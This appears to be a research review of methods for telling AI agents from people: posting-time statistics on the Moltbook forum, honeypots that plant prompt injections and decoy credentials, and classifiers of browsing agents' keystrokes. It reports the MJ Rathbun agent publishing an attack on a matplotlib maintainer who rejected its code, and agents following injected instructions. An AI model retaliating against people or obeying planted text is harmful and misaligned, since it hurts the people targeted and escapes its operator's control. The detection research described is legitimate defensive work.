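Both accounts posted six times in 20 hours, so counting posts would not distinguish them. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts (their standard deviation divided by their mean) is 0 for an account that posts at perfectly regular intervals and, over a long record, about 1 for an account that posts at completely random moments. Bursts of posts separated by long breaks raise it. Dividing by the mean lets us compare an account that posts every hour with one that posts every day.

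### Li's study of Moltbook

Many of Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that wakes an agent periodically through a feature called a heartbeat. Each time it wakes, the agent reads its instructions, looks at the forum, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant. According to Li, Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would therefore post at fairly even intervals, and that a person who told it to post would break the rhythm.

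Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the forum's launch to February 10, 2026. Li calculated the coefficient from posts only, because the timing of a comment depends on when someone else writes something to reply to. Li dropped gaps of less than a second as duplicates and excluded agents with fewer than five posts. This removed 82% of the agents and left 9,838.

| Coefficient of variation | Agents | Share | Li's interpretation |
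|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

By this measure 15.3% of the classifiable agents were autonomous and 54.8% were under human influence.

Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, a mock religion about crustaceans and manifestos against humanity. Three of those agents had coefficients above 1.0 and one had 0.88. Li could not classify the other two from their posting history. Since none scored below 0.5, Li concluded that people had probably staged most of this activity.

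That result is weaker than it sounds because few agents scored below 0.5. If someone picked four classifiable agents at random, there would be about a 51% chance that none was in the autonomous group.

Li also points out that the themes became rarer after a shutdown in early February, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own instructions, also became about four times rarer, so a theme can evidently fade for reasons other than human promoters leaving.

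### Four accounts that commented together

Li's evidence of automation is much stronger for four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, which wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments (32%) in the first dataset. Nearly all of their comments with readable timestamps came on February 5, when the four together averaged more than one comment a second, faster than any person could type.

On 877 occasions, at least two of the four accounts commented on the same post. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. The accounts took an average of about 12 minutes to reach a new post, so unrelated programs would usually have arrived further apart. Li concluded that one person ran all four accounts with a script that posted from each in turn.

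The timing is evidence of coordination, but the number of operators is less certain. Two unrelated programs could also reach the same posts close together if they worked through the same list of new posts at a similar speed. If one script was sending all the accounts to the same places, 877 shared posts is a small number for accounts with more than 130,000 comments.

The comments varied more in wording than those of ordinary Moltbook accounts, with an average similarity of 0.157 compared with 0.258. Li acknowledges that this is evidence against a single operator and suggests that there were several operators, or that one deliberately varied the prompts.

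The four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5% in the later data. They probably did stop, but Li had changed how the comments were collected. The later collection favoured busy posts, and almost all the posts the four accounts targeted had fewer than ten upvotes, so it could have missed some of their activity.

These findings do not rely on the coefficient of variation. Li excluded comments from that measure partly because these four accounts would have distorted the results.

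### Agreement that disappeared

Li published a first version of the study on February 7 and a second on February 12. The first covered 7,807 agents with three or more posts and classed 26.5% of them as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. In the second version, the human-influenced share was 18 percentage points higher.

In the first version, Li also reported that other evidence agreed with the timing. Twitter accounts with no followers owned 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the least regular. Irregular agents also scored higher on a measure of promotional language and other supposed signs of human prompting. Timing accounted for only about 3% of the variation in that score, but Li presented the agreement as validation of the method.

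Neither relationship appeared in the second version. The P values were 0.20 for content and 0.42 for ownership, so differences as large as Li's would not be unusual if timing were unrelated to either. Li now argued that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since somebody can schedule advertisements or prompt an agent at odd hours to write philosophy. Still, anyone who trusted the method because of the earlier agreement now has less reason to trust it.

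The content test in the second version was cruder because it matched keywords instead of having a language model read the posts. This might have hidden a real relationship with content, but it does not explain the ownership result.

### Who came back first?

Without the other evidence, Li relied mainly on Moltbook's shutdown. The site went offline because its database was exposed, and when it returned, it had reset every agent's login token. Li expected this to affect human-directed agents differently from those running on their own.

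The paper gives two accounts of who returned first after the shutdown. In one, human-influenced agents did, because 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. In the other, agents on heartbeats resumed before their human operators did, which raised the autonomous share to 47.9% between February 3 and 6. Li treats both accounts as support for the method, but the shutdown cannot test the method if either order of return would confirm it.

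The reset is also a poor way to separate the two groups, because even an agent that normally ran unattended needed someone to reconnect it. How quickly an agent returned may mostly reflect how soon its owner noticed the problem.

The comparison figure is also out of date. The 36.9% comes from the first version of the study, and the equivalent figure in the second version is 54.8%. Using the newer figure would cut the difference from 51 percentage points to 33.

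Some of the remaining difference may come from how the shutdown affects the calculation. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for fourteen days, except during a 44-hour shutdown. It would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, giving a coefficient of variation of 1.02, so it would count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Li describes removing very short gaps but not the shutdown gap. An agent that posted on both sides of the shutdown would have this long gap in its record, unlike one that joined afterwards, so the agents that came back early could look irregular for that reason alone.

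Even the dates of the shutdown are uncertain. Li puts the start at 17:35 on January 31 and the end at 13:25 on February 3, which is 68 hours, not 44. Another passage gives February 1 as the start, which would fit the 44-hour figure. With either start date, Moltbook would have been offline throughout February 2, yet Li counts 101 comments that day from the four accounts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of Moltbook, also reports a spike in activity around February 1 and 2. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, with AI tools doing much of the analysis, and warns that errors may remain.

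### Agents that don't always post

More fundamentally, even perfect data may not show a regular posting rhythm, because the heartbeat determines when an agent wakes, and the agent may then decide it has nothing to add.

Suppose a timer wakes an agent every *T* hours, and each time it posts with probability *p*, regardless of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1−*p*)/*p*. Multiplying both by *T* gives the gaps in hours, and *T* cancels when one is divided by the other:

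coefficient of variation = (*T*√(1−*p*)/*p*) ÷ (*T*/*p*) = √(1−*p*)

The score depends only on how often the agent posts when it wakes, and it falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than 75% of its wake-ups. An agent that posts nine times out of ten scores 0.32, one that posts half the time scores 0.71, and one that posts a tenth of the time scores 0.95. All three run without human direction, but Li's thresholds would class only the first as autonomous. The measure is best at finding agents that post almost every time they wake, but a simple script does that too.

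Selectivity of this kind cannot raise the coefficient above 1, but other ordinary behaviour can. An agent that runs every four hours and publishes three posts in quick succession scores about 1.4. A change of schedule can also raise the coefficient. Zerhoudi and colleagues found from archived copies of Moltbook's instructions that the forum changed its recommended interval from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5, in the middle of Li's study. An agent that followed the instructions exactly and posted at every visit, for eight days on the old schedule and five on the new one, would score about 1.2.

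The instructions can also change how selective agents are. Around March 1, Moltbook told agents not to post just because time had passed, and Zerhoudi and colleagues measured a 48% fall in daily posts. If each agent posted on fewer of its visits, its coefficient would rise even though its owner had done nothing.

The opposite error is also possible. Li accepts that operators could schedule their prompts to imitate a heartbeat, but someone who prompts an agent every morning after breakfast may also score close to 0 without trying to.

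Agents with few posts are also much more likely than agents with long records to be falsely labeled "autonomous" by chance. If an account posts five times at random moments, the probability that it scores below 0.5 is between about 13% and 20%, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. With three posts, the minimum in Li's first version, the probability is between about 35% and 50%. Raising the minimum to five would therefore have removed some false "autonomous" labels by itself.

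The regular agents may not have been following the four-hour heartbeat. Li reports that they posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once per visit can make only six posts. Many must have been on another schedule, such as the half-hourly one or a timer in a plain script.

### Checking against known agents

Li had no ground truth about which agents people were prompting, so nobody can calculate how often the labels are wrong. Researchers who run their own agents on Moltbook know which ones are autonomous, so applying Li's thresholds to those agents would show how many the method misses. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents of this kind, which a scheduler woke every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions each over a week.

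Maintenance could disturb the timing even in this experiment. When a session hit a limit on server resources or requests, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. In those cases, a person affected when the agent was active without telling it what to write.

To measure the opposite error, researchers would also need agents that people prompted by hand. With both groups, they could estimate a likelihood ratio for a low coefficient and perhaps find thresholds that work better. Until then, the 15.3% and 54.8% figures describe how evenly Moltbook's agents posted. Treating them as the shares of autonomous and human-directed agents requires an assumption that was not tested in the study.

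### Other readings of Moltbook's timing

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, a philosopher's study of the same forum, accepts that a steady heartbeat is a useful sign of automation across a population, and writes that regularity can be "dispositive". But Lewis argues that irregular timing is "only evidential", because an agent may wake early when somebody mentions it, or stop when its owner closes a laptop or runs out of credit for model calls.

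Lewis looks instead for comments that arrive faster than anyone could write them. An agent called eudaemon_0 published 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven days, and 19% of the gaps between its comments were shorter than a second. In one case, comments of 704 and 763 characters arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart. A person could prepare two comments and have a script release them together, but doing so thousands of times would take an enormous amount of work.

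This is very good evidence that software wrote and submitted the comments. Lewis goes further and says that such patterns rule out a human puppeteer. They do rule out a person typing each comment, but an owner could still produce the same timestamps by telling an agent to answer every thread about security and letting it write hundreds of replies.

Li traces one viral theme, claims of consciousness, to a January 28 post about "error correction" in several fields, and suggests that a person carefully composed it. The post probably came from an agent called Dominus, since Lewis lists a Dominus post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". That same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. The account that apparently started the theme was therefore using automation despite its irregular posting, though its owner may still have chosen the subject.

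Zerhoudi and colleagues also used the coefficient of variation. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, then examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end. Of these, 99 had coefficients well above 0.7, the study's threshold for irregular timing. Li would take values above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting, but Zerhoudi and colleagues interpreted high values in almost the opposite way, concluding that the agents were automated programs working in bursts.

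The speed of the bursts supports that conclusion. About 26% of the gaps were shorter than a second, and the busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The two studies measured different things, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and chose only very active agents. But their results show that a high coefficient can come from a machine as easily as from a person, so the length of the gaps was needed to tell which it was.

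### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Timing also became evidence in a dispute about a single agent. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, on GitHub, a site where developers share and review software. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) reported on February 12.

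Shambaugh collected the account's public GitHub activity with help from a reader, Robert Lehmann. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The hit piece appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. He called the pattern "good evidence" that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

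A person working alone would almost certainly have slept during those 59 hours, so the record is strong evidence of automation. It is much weaker evidence about who decided to attack Shambaugh, because the public activity would have looked the same if an operator had sent the agent a one-line order and then left it alone. Shambaugh said at the time that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the post.

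Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have revealed when its operator was awake. But when an agent replies to people, its activity can follow their daily rhythm. This agent was often answering other people, and Shambaugh thought the plot mostly showed when GitHub users in the United States were active.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement The Shamblog published, the operator described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to create its own scheduled reminders for nearly everything, including checking for mentions, finding projects and proposing changes. This fits the regular activity Shambaugh found.

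The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had sent the agent only short messages and supervised it little. When the agent asked about comments from other developers, the operator typically answered "you respond, dont ask me". After people complained about the attack, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. The Decoder reported that the operator also apologised to Shambaugh.

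Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was only pretending to be an agent. Besides the timing, he cited the agent's long posts, which it produced back to back, with research and factual mistakes, faster than a person could have by hand. He also cited differences between those posts and the operator's statement in style, spelling and type of apostrophe. These differences suggest that the two texts had different writers, but the operator could still have ordered the attack without writing it.

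Some of the other evidence came from the operator or from accounts the operator controlled. For example, the personality file in the operator's statement matched the one the agent had posted, but the operator could have supplied both. Shambaugh recognised that the statement might be invented. The operator was anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and left it running for days after the attack.

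To support the 5%, Shambaugh cited a study from Tsinghua University, where Li works, as estimating that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from humans "masquerading as bots". Li's figure was the share of classifiable agents with irregular timing, not a share of activity or a count of people posing as agents. Shambaugh added that it was unclear whether the figure meant people prompting agents or something more manual. By Li's reasoning, steady activity like MJ Rathbun's would in any case point towards autonomy.

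The operator's complete messages to the agent would be much better evidence than the timing of its posts, but Shambaugh had only the public GitHub record and the operator's description of those messages. Model providers may have kept some of the prompts, but the operator had switched between several providers.

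## Decoy servers that test whether a visitor is an agent

Shambaugh could study only what MJ Rathbun had already done in public, but someone who runs a server can test a visitor and see how it reacts. A honeypot, a decoy server built to attract and record intruders, suits this well because hardly anyone has an honest reason to log in to it.

The usual test has two parts. First, the honeypot places a written request where an intruder will find it, and only a visitor that reads the request would follow it. Trent (2026), in *Let's Build Together*, explains that agents are useful because they read things and act on what they read, whereas a scraper given the same paragraph just collects the links. Second, the server measures how long the visitor takes to respond. A script should fail to follow the request, and a person should respond too slowly to pass as an agent because they have to read and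 type.

The request is a prompt injection, like the ones X users sent to suspected bots, but the server shows it to every visitor and times the answer.

### Palisade Research's honeypot

Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, were apparently the first to try this on real attackers. Their paper *LLM Agent Honeypot* (October 2024, revised January 2025) describes a modified version of Cowrie, an existing honeypot that imitates a server accepting remote logins. They ran it on 10 IP addresses in various countries, pointed sensitive-looking domain names at it and listed it on search engines that hackers use.

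The requests appeared in the login banner, the output of common commands and some of the files. A visitor that followed one could then receive others, including a general-knowledge question and an attempt to make an agent reveal its instructions. The general-knowledge question matters because a crude script that runs every command it finds might pass a simpler test by accident.

Reworr and Volkov set the time limit by testing their own agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Human testers needed several seconds. Most of the ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot also reacted in under 1.7 seconds, so a fast reply could help rule out a person but not an ordinary bot.

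The honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents in about three months. Palisade calls a visitor "potential" if it followed a planted request and "confirmed" if it also responded quickly enough. In one session, the median response time was 1.7 seconds, right at the limit for confirmation, though the visitor never revealed its instructions. In another, the visitor followed the requests but often waited more than 10 seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a person who happened to comply. It could also have been somebody copying text between the server and a chatbot, which would involve a language model but not an autonomous agent.

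By December 2025, Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of them confirmed. The 11 unconfirmed cases came from four IP addresses, two of them in the same small block, so they may represent as few as three visitors.

### Eight detections in eight million

A test that wrongly flagged one interaction in a million would have produced about eight detections by itself:

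8,130,731 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 8.1

Palisade would need a much lower error rate to be confident that most of the eight were agents, which is hard to demonstrate. When a test makes no errors in *n* trials, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would therefore take about 30 million interactions with visitors known not to be agents, with no false alarms.

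The eight detections may still be real agents. A script has almost no chance of answering a general-knowledge question, so the rate at which scripts are mistaken for agents could be far below one in a million. People are more likely to be mistaken for agents, and nobody knows how many visited. If there were 1,000 human sessions and 1% of those visitors answered out of curiosity, ten people would be counted as potential agents. The time limit should exclude most of them, so the confirmed cases are much better evidence than the potential ones.

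The number of interactions is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. One address accounted for 156,368 of the interactions on the 2025 dashboard, so one detection per million interactions doesn't mean that one attacker in a million was using an agent.

The honeypot could also have missed agents, so its eight detections may be an undercount even if some of them were mistakes. Reworr and Volkov's own GPT-4o agents followed some kinds of request much more often than others, and an agent that ignored every request would have looked like an ordinary bot.

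### Slower models

The 1.7-second limit came from one model, and many newer models reason before they act. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) includes a timed record of an agent running Kimi-K3 in the OpenClaw harness as it attacked one of the paper's decoys. In one run of eight requests, the gaps ranged from roughly 4 to 9 seconds. If the agent had taken that long to follow one of Palisade's instructions, Palisade would have counted it as a potential agent but not a confirmed one.

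Agents can also be much faster than the limit. In the same experiments, a Grok-4.6 agent sent five different model names in under half a second, presumably by running a short script it had written. A fast answer to a question that requires reading is still good evidence that the visitor is not a person at a keyboard, but investigators can no longer infer much from a slow one.

Raising the limit to 10 seconds would also flag people who type quickly. A better test might require a longer answer. During one nine-second gap, the Kimi-K3 agent produced a 62-word paragraph, which would take most people more than a minute to type. A person could paste in a chatbot's answer, but probably not within nine seconds of seeing the question.

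### Decoys built for language models

A decoy can also exploit how models read by presenting false information instead of instructions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) tests 15 techniques for delaying, stopping or detecting attacking agents, and most of them rely on plausible false information. For example, a planted note might describe a nonexistent weakness or direct the agent to a fake login page.

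Ayzenshteyn and colleagues wrote 249 such messages and placed each in 17 kinds of location, such as web pages and configuration files. They tested them on three AI hacking tools, using four models from 2024. A language model judged the responses and rated the techniques as successful 55% to 68% of the time on average, depending on which of the four models was tested.

They also ran complete attacks on 11 practice machines, using a tool called PentestGPT with GPT-4o. The tool failed in all 33 runs against machines with decoys, which is why the paper reports a 100% success rate for the decoys. Without decoys, the tool succeeded in 14 of 33 runs and never got into four of the 11 machines. The decoys made a large difference, but many of the attacks would have failed anyway.

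Another of their techniques for telling agents from people doesn't rely on timing. They planted a password containing special characters that a model and a person tend to copy differently, so the version a visitor later enters indicates whether a model or a person read it. However, the human comparison used only one text editor, and other programs may handle the characters differently. A person who had a chatbot read the file might also enter the model's version.

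Adding prompt injections generally made the decoys less effective, often because the model or its provider recognised an attempt at manipulation. Warning the agent about decoys cut their success rate from 84% to 1%, but the agent then also treated 94% of harmless information as a trap, which would make it nearly useless for hacking. More capable models may be able to tell decoys from harmless information.

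### Questions the agent has to answer

By late 2026, agents had become good at spotting prompt injections. Pasquini and colleagues had five models attack a decoy that contained a well-known type of injection, meant to get the agent to name its model. No agent gave the right name in any of the 30 runs, and every agent identified the text as a prompt injection. In 12 of the 21 runs suitable for this comparison, the agent then called the server a honeypot or trap because of the injection.

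The researchers got much better results when they made the model name a required field in the connection procedure, presented as an ordinary technical detail. The agents had to connect to reach credentials that looked valuable, and they gave their real model name in 14 of 15 runs.

The injections failed, but agents still sent messages 27 times to the address given in the injected text. These messages were empty or contained a placeholder or a false name. They might have helped an investigator who only wanted to know whether the visitor could read, although some scanners also send messages to any address they discover.

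Across 15 models, the decoys that combined declared names with writing-style analysis identified the right model at least 90% of the time. Other decoys identified the harness from details such as how long it waited for a slow command, with 92% accuracy across four harnesses. No people or ordinary scripts took part, so the results don't show how well the decoys distinguish agents from other visitors.

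An agent's statement about which model it runs on is weak evidence, even if nobody has told it to lie. Of the 16,925 names agents declared in the main experiments, 46% were wrong, and many belonged to retired models. Pasquini and colleagues improved accuracy by rejecting commonly borrowed names and accepting the first plausible one that remained. When they told agents to give a particular false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs. The researchers could still identify the right model from writing style in 77% of those cases, but only because they already had samples from each model.

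### Counts from newer honeypots

Several newer honeypots imitate AI services, which attackers want to use to run models at the owner's expense. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) used four honeypots that copied the interface of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The honeypots recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses in the 84 days from June 29 to September 20, 2026. The paper also cites HIVE-AI, a similar project that received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days.

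These figures are for attacks on AI systems, not attacks by AI agents. Most of the visitors were automated programs looking for exposed servers and listing their models. A single address sent 63,690 requests, about 22% of the total. Many visitors asked the honeypot to repeat a phrase or do simple arithmetic, apparently to check whether a real model was behind it. A plain script can send such prompts, so they are not evidence that the visitor was an agent.

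A honeypot can sometimes record an agent more directly. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) describes an attacker who set up Strix, an autonomous hacking agent, to run on infrastructure the attacker had hijacked. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, could see the attacker configuring Strix, so it didn't have to infer the agent from timing or a reply.

Most cases are less clear. A summary on daily.dev describes a web honeypot that received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one exit point of the Tor network. The visitor switched tools, changed tactics and extracted fake credentials from the page's code. All of this fits an agent, but a skilled person could also keep up that pace of about one request every 20 seconds. Many people share a Tor exit point, so the requests may have come from more than one visitor.

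### Zenity's probe of Moltbook

Zenity Labs also ran a test on Moltbook, where it expected to find agents. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes posts that encouraged readers to follow a harmless link to a site that recorded each visitor's IP address. In less than a week, the site received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries, including 468 addresses in the United States.

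Zenity had first tested posts on its own agents, which ran GPT-5.2 and Claude models. These agents largely ignored simple injections but responded well to stories and open questions about how agents work. A test that relied on simple injections would probably have missed many of the agents that Zenity reached.

Zenity counted each address as one agent, although agents can share an address or use several. Moltbook told agents to check in every 30 minutes, but new posts stayed visible among the newest for only about five to ten minutes. An agent on that schedule had about a one in six to one in three chance of seeing any given post there, so Zenity considered its count a lower bound.

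But people can read Moltbook too, and crawlers follow links. Zenity says its map includes only agents, but doesn't explain how it excluded other visitors. *Prompt Injection Experiment* tested instructions planted on a web page and recorded 48 outside requests. Of these, 11 contained part of the response the instructions asked for, and none contained all of it. ByteDance's crawler followed the planted link five times without carrying out the instructions. OpenAI's crawler also reached the link, but left the agent's name blank or sent the placeholder unchanged. A visit to a link is therefore much weaker evidence of an agent than an answer that requires understanding the text.

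Zenity's results suggest that many agents acted on a stranger's post without their owners checking it first. They are weaker evidence of how autonomous those agents were in general, because an owner who dictates an agent's posts may still leave it to follow links unattended.

### What honeypots miss

An agent that recognises a honeypot may avoid it. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when it had information about their telltale signs, and 19% of the time without it. The visitors that a well-known honeypot catches are therefore likely to be the less careful ones.

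Honeypots also detect only agents that are looking for the kind of system they imitate. The OpenAI agents that used DseWiki were looking for public statistics, so Palisade's honeypot, which looked like a poorly protected server, would probably never have attracted them. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that attackers with more valuable targets may use methods their honeypot would not record. They designed it to find autonomous agents, not people who use AI for part of an attack.

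### Acting on somebody else's agent

Recording what an intruder does on one's own server is relatively uncontroversial, but these tests also try to influence software that belongs to someone else. Asking an agent to reveal its instructions could expose its owner's private information. This is a bigger problem on a public website than on a honeypot, because the agent there may be a shopping assistant working for an ordinary customer.

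Some decoys run code on the attacker's system. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that the security company NebuSec built seven such decoys for ARTEX, the hacking tool involved in the WorkOS breach. In laboratory tests, six of them ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's container, the isolated environment it works in, in 33 of 36 attempts. The seventh succeeded in all eight of its attempts. Such access could reveal far more about an operator than a written answer.

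Pasquini and colleagues rule out this approach for general use because it can amount to hacking back. Many countries prohibit accessing a computer without permission, and being attacked usually doesn't give the victim a right to break into the attacker's machine. The machine may also belong to someone else. If the Strix agent that Zenity saw had attacked a honeypot of this kind, the honeypot's code could have run on infrastructure hijacked from another victim. An attack may also be unintended, as the researcher in the WorkOS case said.

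Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, who also made agents run untrusted code, kept their experiments on isolated machines. Zenity worked with live agents and went no further than a harmless link, but it still did not ask the owners before getting their software to act. It also upvoted its own posts and worked around Moltbook's limits on posting.

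## Laboratory studies of how browsing agents click, type and scroll

A website can also look for agents by recording visitors' clicks, key presses and scrolls, without planting anything for agents to read. A small program in the web page runs in the visitor's browser and sends the record back to the site. In 2026 several research groups built websites that did this, sent agents and people to them, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. The researchers knew which visitors were agents, so these studies have the ground truth that Li's study of Moltbook lacked.

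### What a page can record

A browser fingerprint describes the visitor's software and device, including the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. A page can collect it almost immediately, and it usually stays the same for the whole visit.

A behavioural fingerprint describes what the visitor does. The browser generates an "event" whenever the visitor presses or releases a key, moves the pointer, scrolls the page or pastes text. The page can time these events to the millisecond, so it can calculate how long the visitor holds each key and how soon they press the next one.

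Researchers describe each session with numbers called features, such as the median time between keystrokes, and label it with the visitor that produced it. A training program looks for combinations of features that predict the labels. Several of the studies use XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the session included a paste, and each new tree corrects some of the mistakes of the earlier ones. The researchers keep some sessions out of training and use them to test the finished model.

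A classifier of this kind can assign only the labels in its training data, so it normally gives one of those labels to an unfamiliar type of visitor.

### Seven agents and 56 students

In May 2026, *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared people with seven browsing agents. Five were commercial: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source. Each agent completed 1,000 trials on a purpose-built website, divided among booking a flight, putting three keyboards in a shopping cart, and posting a summary of a forum discussion. Every visitor had a page with its own random address, which kept strangers and crawlers out of the data.

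The human visitors were 56 undergraduates at the University of California, Davis, who used their own computers and did each task three times. That should have produced 504 sessions, but the paper reports 546, so some students must have done extra runs or the researchers counted sessions differently.

The researchers extracted 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from each session, trained XGBoost on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. The task was to identify the specific agent, not just to separate agents from people.

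| Features | F1, agents only | F1, agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | 0.9993 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

A score of 0.9994 is consistent with a single mistake in about 1,500 test sessions.

The browser features did worse because Atlas, Claude and Browser Use all ran on the same Mac, which had the same fingerprint whichever agent was using it. All of Atlas's sessions came from that Mac, but only some of the other two agents' sessions did, so the classifier labelled the fingerprint "Atlas" and misidentified the other agents' sessions from that Mac.

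### Pasted text, fast keys and a jumping pointer

The agents differed from the students, and from each other, in how they entered text.

| Visitor | Usual way of entering text | Time each key stays down | Gap before the next key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Typing | 97 ms | 120 ms |
| Manus | Typing | 53 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Skyvern | Filling in most of a long text at once, then typing the last 20 characters | 11 ms | 9.5 ms |
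| Browser Use | Typing | 10 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Filling in the whole field at once, or typing when told to | 0.9 ms | 0.6 ms |
| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | Pasting | Not comparable | None |

The gaps between the students' keystrokes also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for every agent that typed. Students also often pressed the next key before releasing the previous one.

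In the forum task, agents were told to type their reply instead of pasting it, but only Claude changed its method. ChatGPT Agent sometimes identified its computer as a Mac but still pasted with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut, instead of the Mac's Command+V.

These habits come from the harness. Skyvern's published code contains the rule about the last 20 characters and sets a gap of 10 milliseconds, close to the 9.5 that Wang and colleagues measured. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds and releases each key after 1 millisecond, but the website measured a gap of 5.3 milliseconds and a release after 10.2. The researchers think the browser was handling the keystrokes in batches. If so, the measured timing depends partly on how quickly the computer can draw the page, and the same agent may look slightly different on another machine.

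The agents' pointers jumped to each click target with no movement in between, while a student moving a mouse caused the browser to generate a continuous stream of events along a curved path.

Scrolling varied more among the agents. Skyvern and Manus often jumped instantly to a particular item, probably because they could locate it in the page's code. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled down in separate steps, as a program would if it had to process a new screenshot after each one. Most agents scrolled a shorter distance and for less time than the students, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer.

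People can leave some of these traces too. A password manager fills in a field without any typing, many people paste text, and someone using a touchscreen doesn't move a pointer across the page before tapping. Whether a session contained a paste was the most informative behavioural feature in the combined classifier, but if the students followed the instruction not to paste their forum replies, their sessions would have contained fewer pastes than ordinary browsing does. Keystrokes five milliseconds apart are much better evidence of software, because nobody types that fast.

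### How many people could it wrongly flag?

The 0.9994 figure is weak evidence of how often the classifier would mistake a person for an agent, because the test included only about 109 human sessions, a fifth of 546. Even if the classifier labelled all of them correctly, its true false positive rate could be as high as roughly 2.7%, by the same 3/*n* rule used for Palisade's honeypot.

On a website where one visitor in 300 is an agent, as in Packer's estimate, a classifier with that error rate would flag about eight people for every agent. To flag no more people than agents, it would need a false positive rate below about 0.33%. To show that it meets this rate, the researchers would need to test it on about 900 human sessions without a false positive.

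The sessions should also come from different people. The paper describes an ordinary 80–20 split and doesn't mention keeping each student's sessions together. In a random split, nearly every student in the test data would also be in the training data, since a student with nine sessions has less than a one in a million chance of having all nine put in the test set. The classifier may therefore have been tested mostly on students whose typing and computers were already in its training data. If errors depend on the person, the 109 sessions from at most 56 students count as no more than 56 independent tests, which raises the limit to about 5%.

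The true rate could still be far lower. The difference between 5 and 120 milliseconds is so large that a classifier relying on keystrokes would hardly ever confuse the two. But this argument rests on the typing measurements, not the F1 score, and it doesn't apply to visitors who never type.

Wang and colleagues also trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. With behaviour alone, F1 fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. Adding the browser features raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. The same laboratory machines and students' computers appeared in all three tasks, so much of that recovery may have come from recognising the computers.

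### Cloudflare's free tools

The researchers then turned on two free Cloudflare tools for blocking AI bots and sent all seven agents to the site again. The tools fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and had probably identified itself. The other six finished their tasks, although Cloudflare stopped some requests from Anthropic's, Perplexity's and OpenAI's servers.

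Wang and colleagues contrast this with their own classifier, which detected all seven agents. That comparison favours their classifier because they had trained it on thousands of sessions from those agents on that website. Cloudflare's free tools mainly look for known AI crawlers, and a company that protects many different websites has to be much more careful not to block people. Still, the result shows that site owners shouldn't expect these tools to stop browsing agents.

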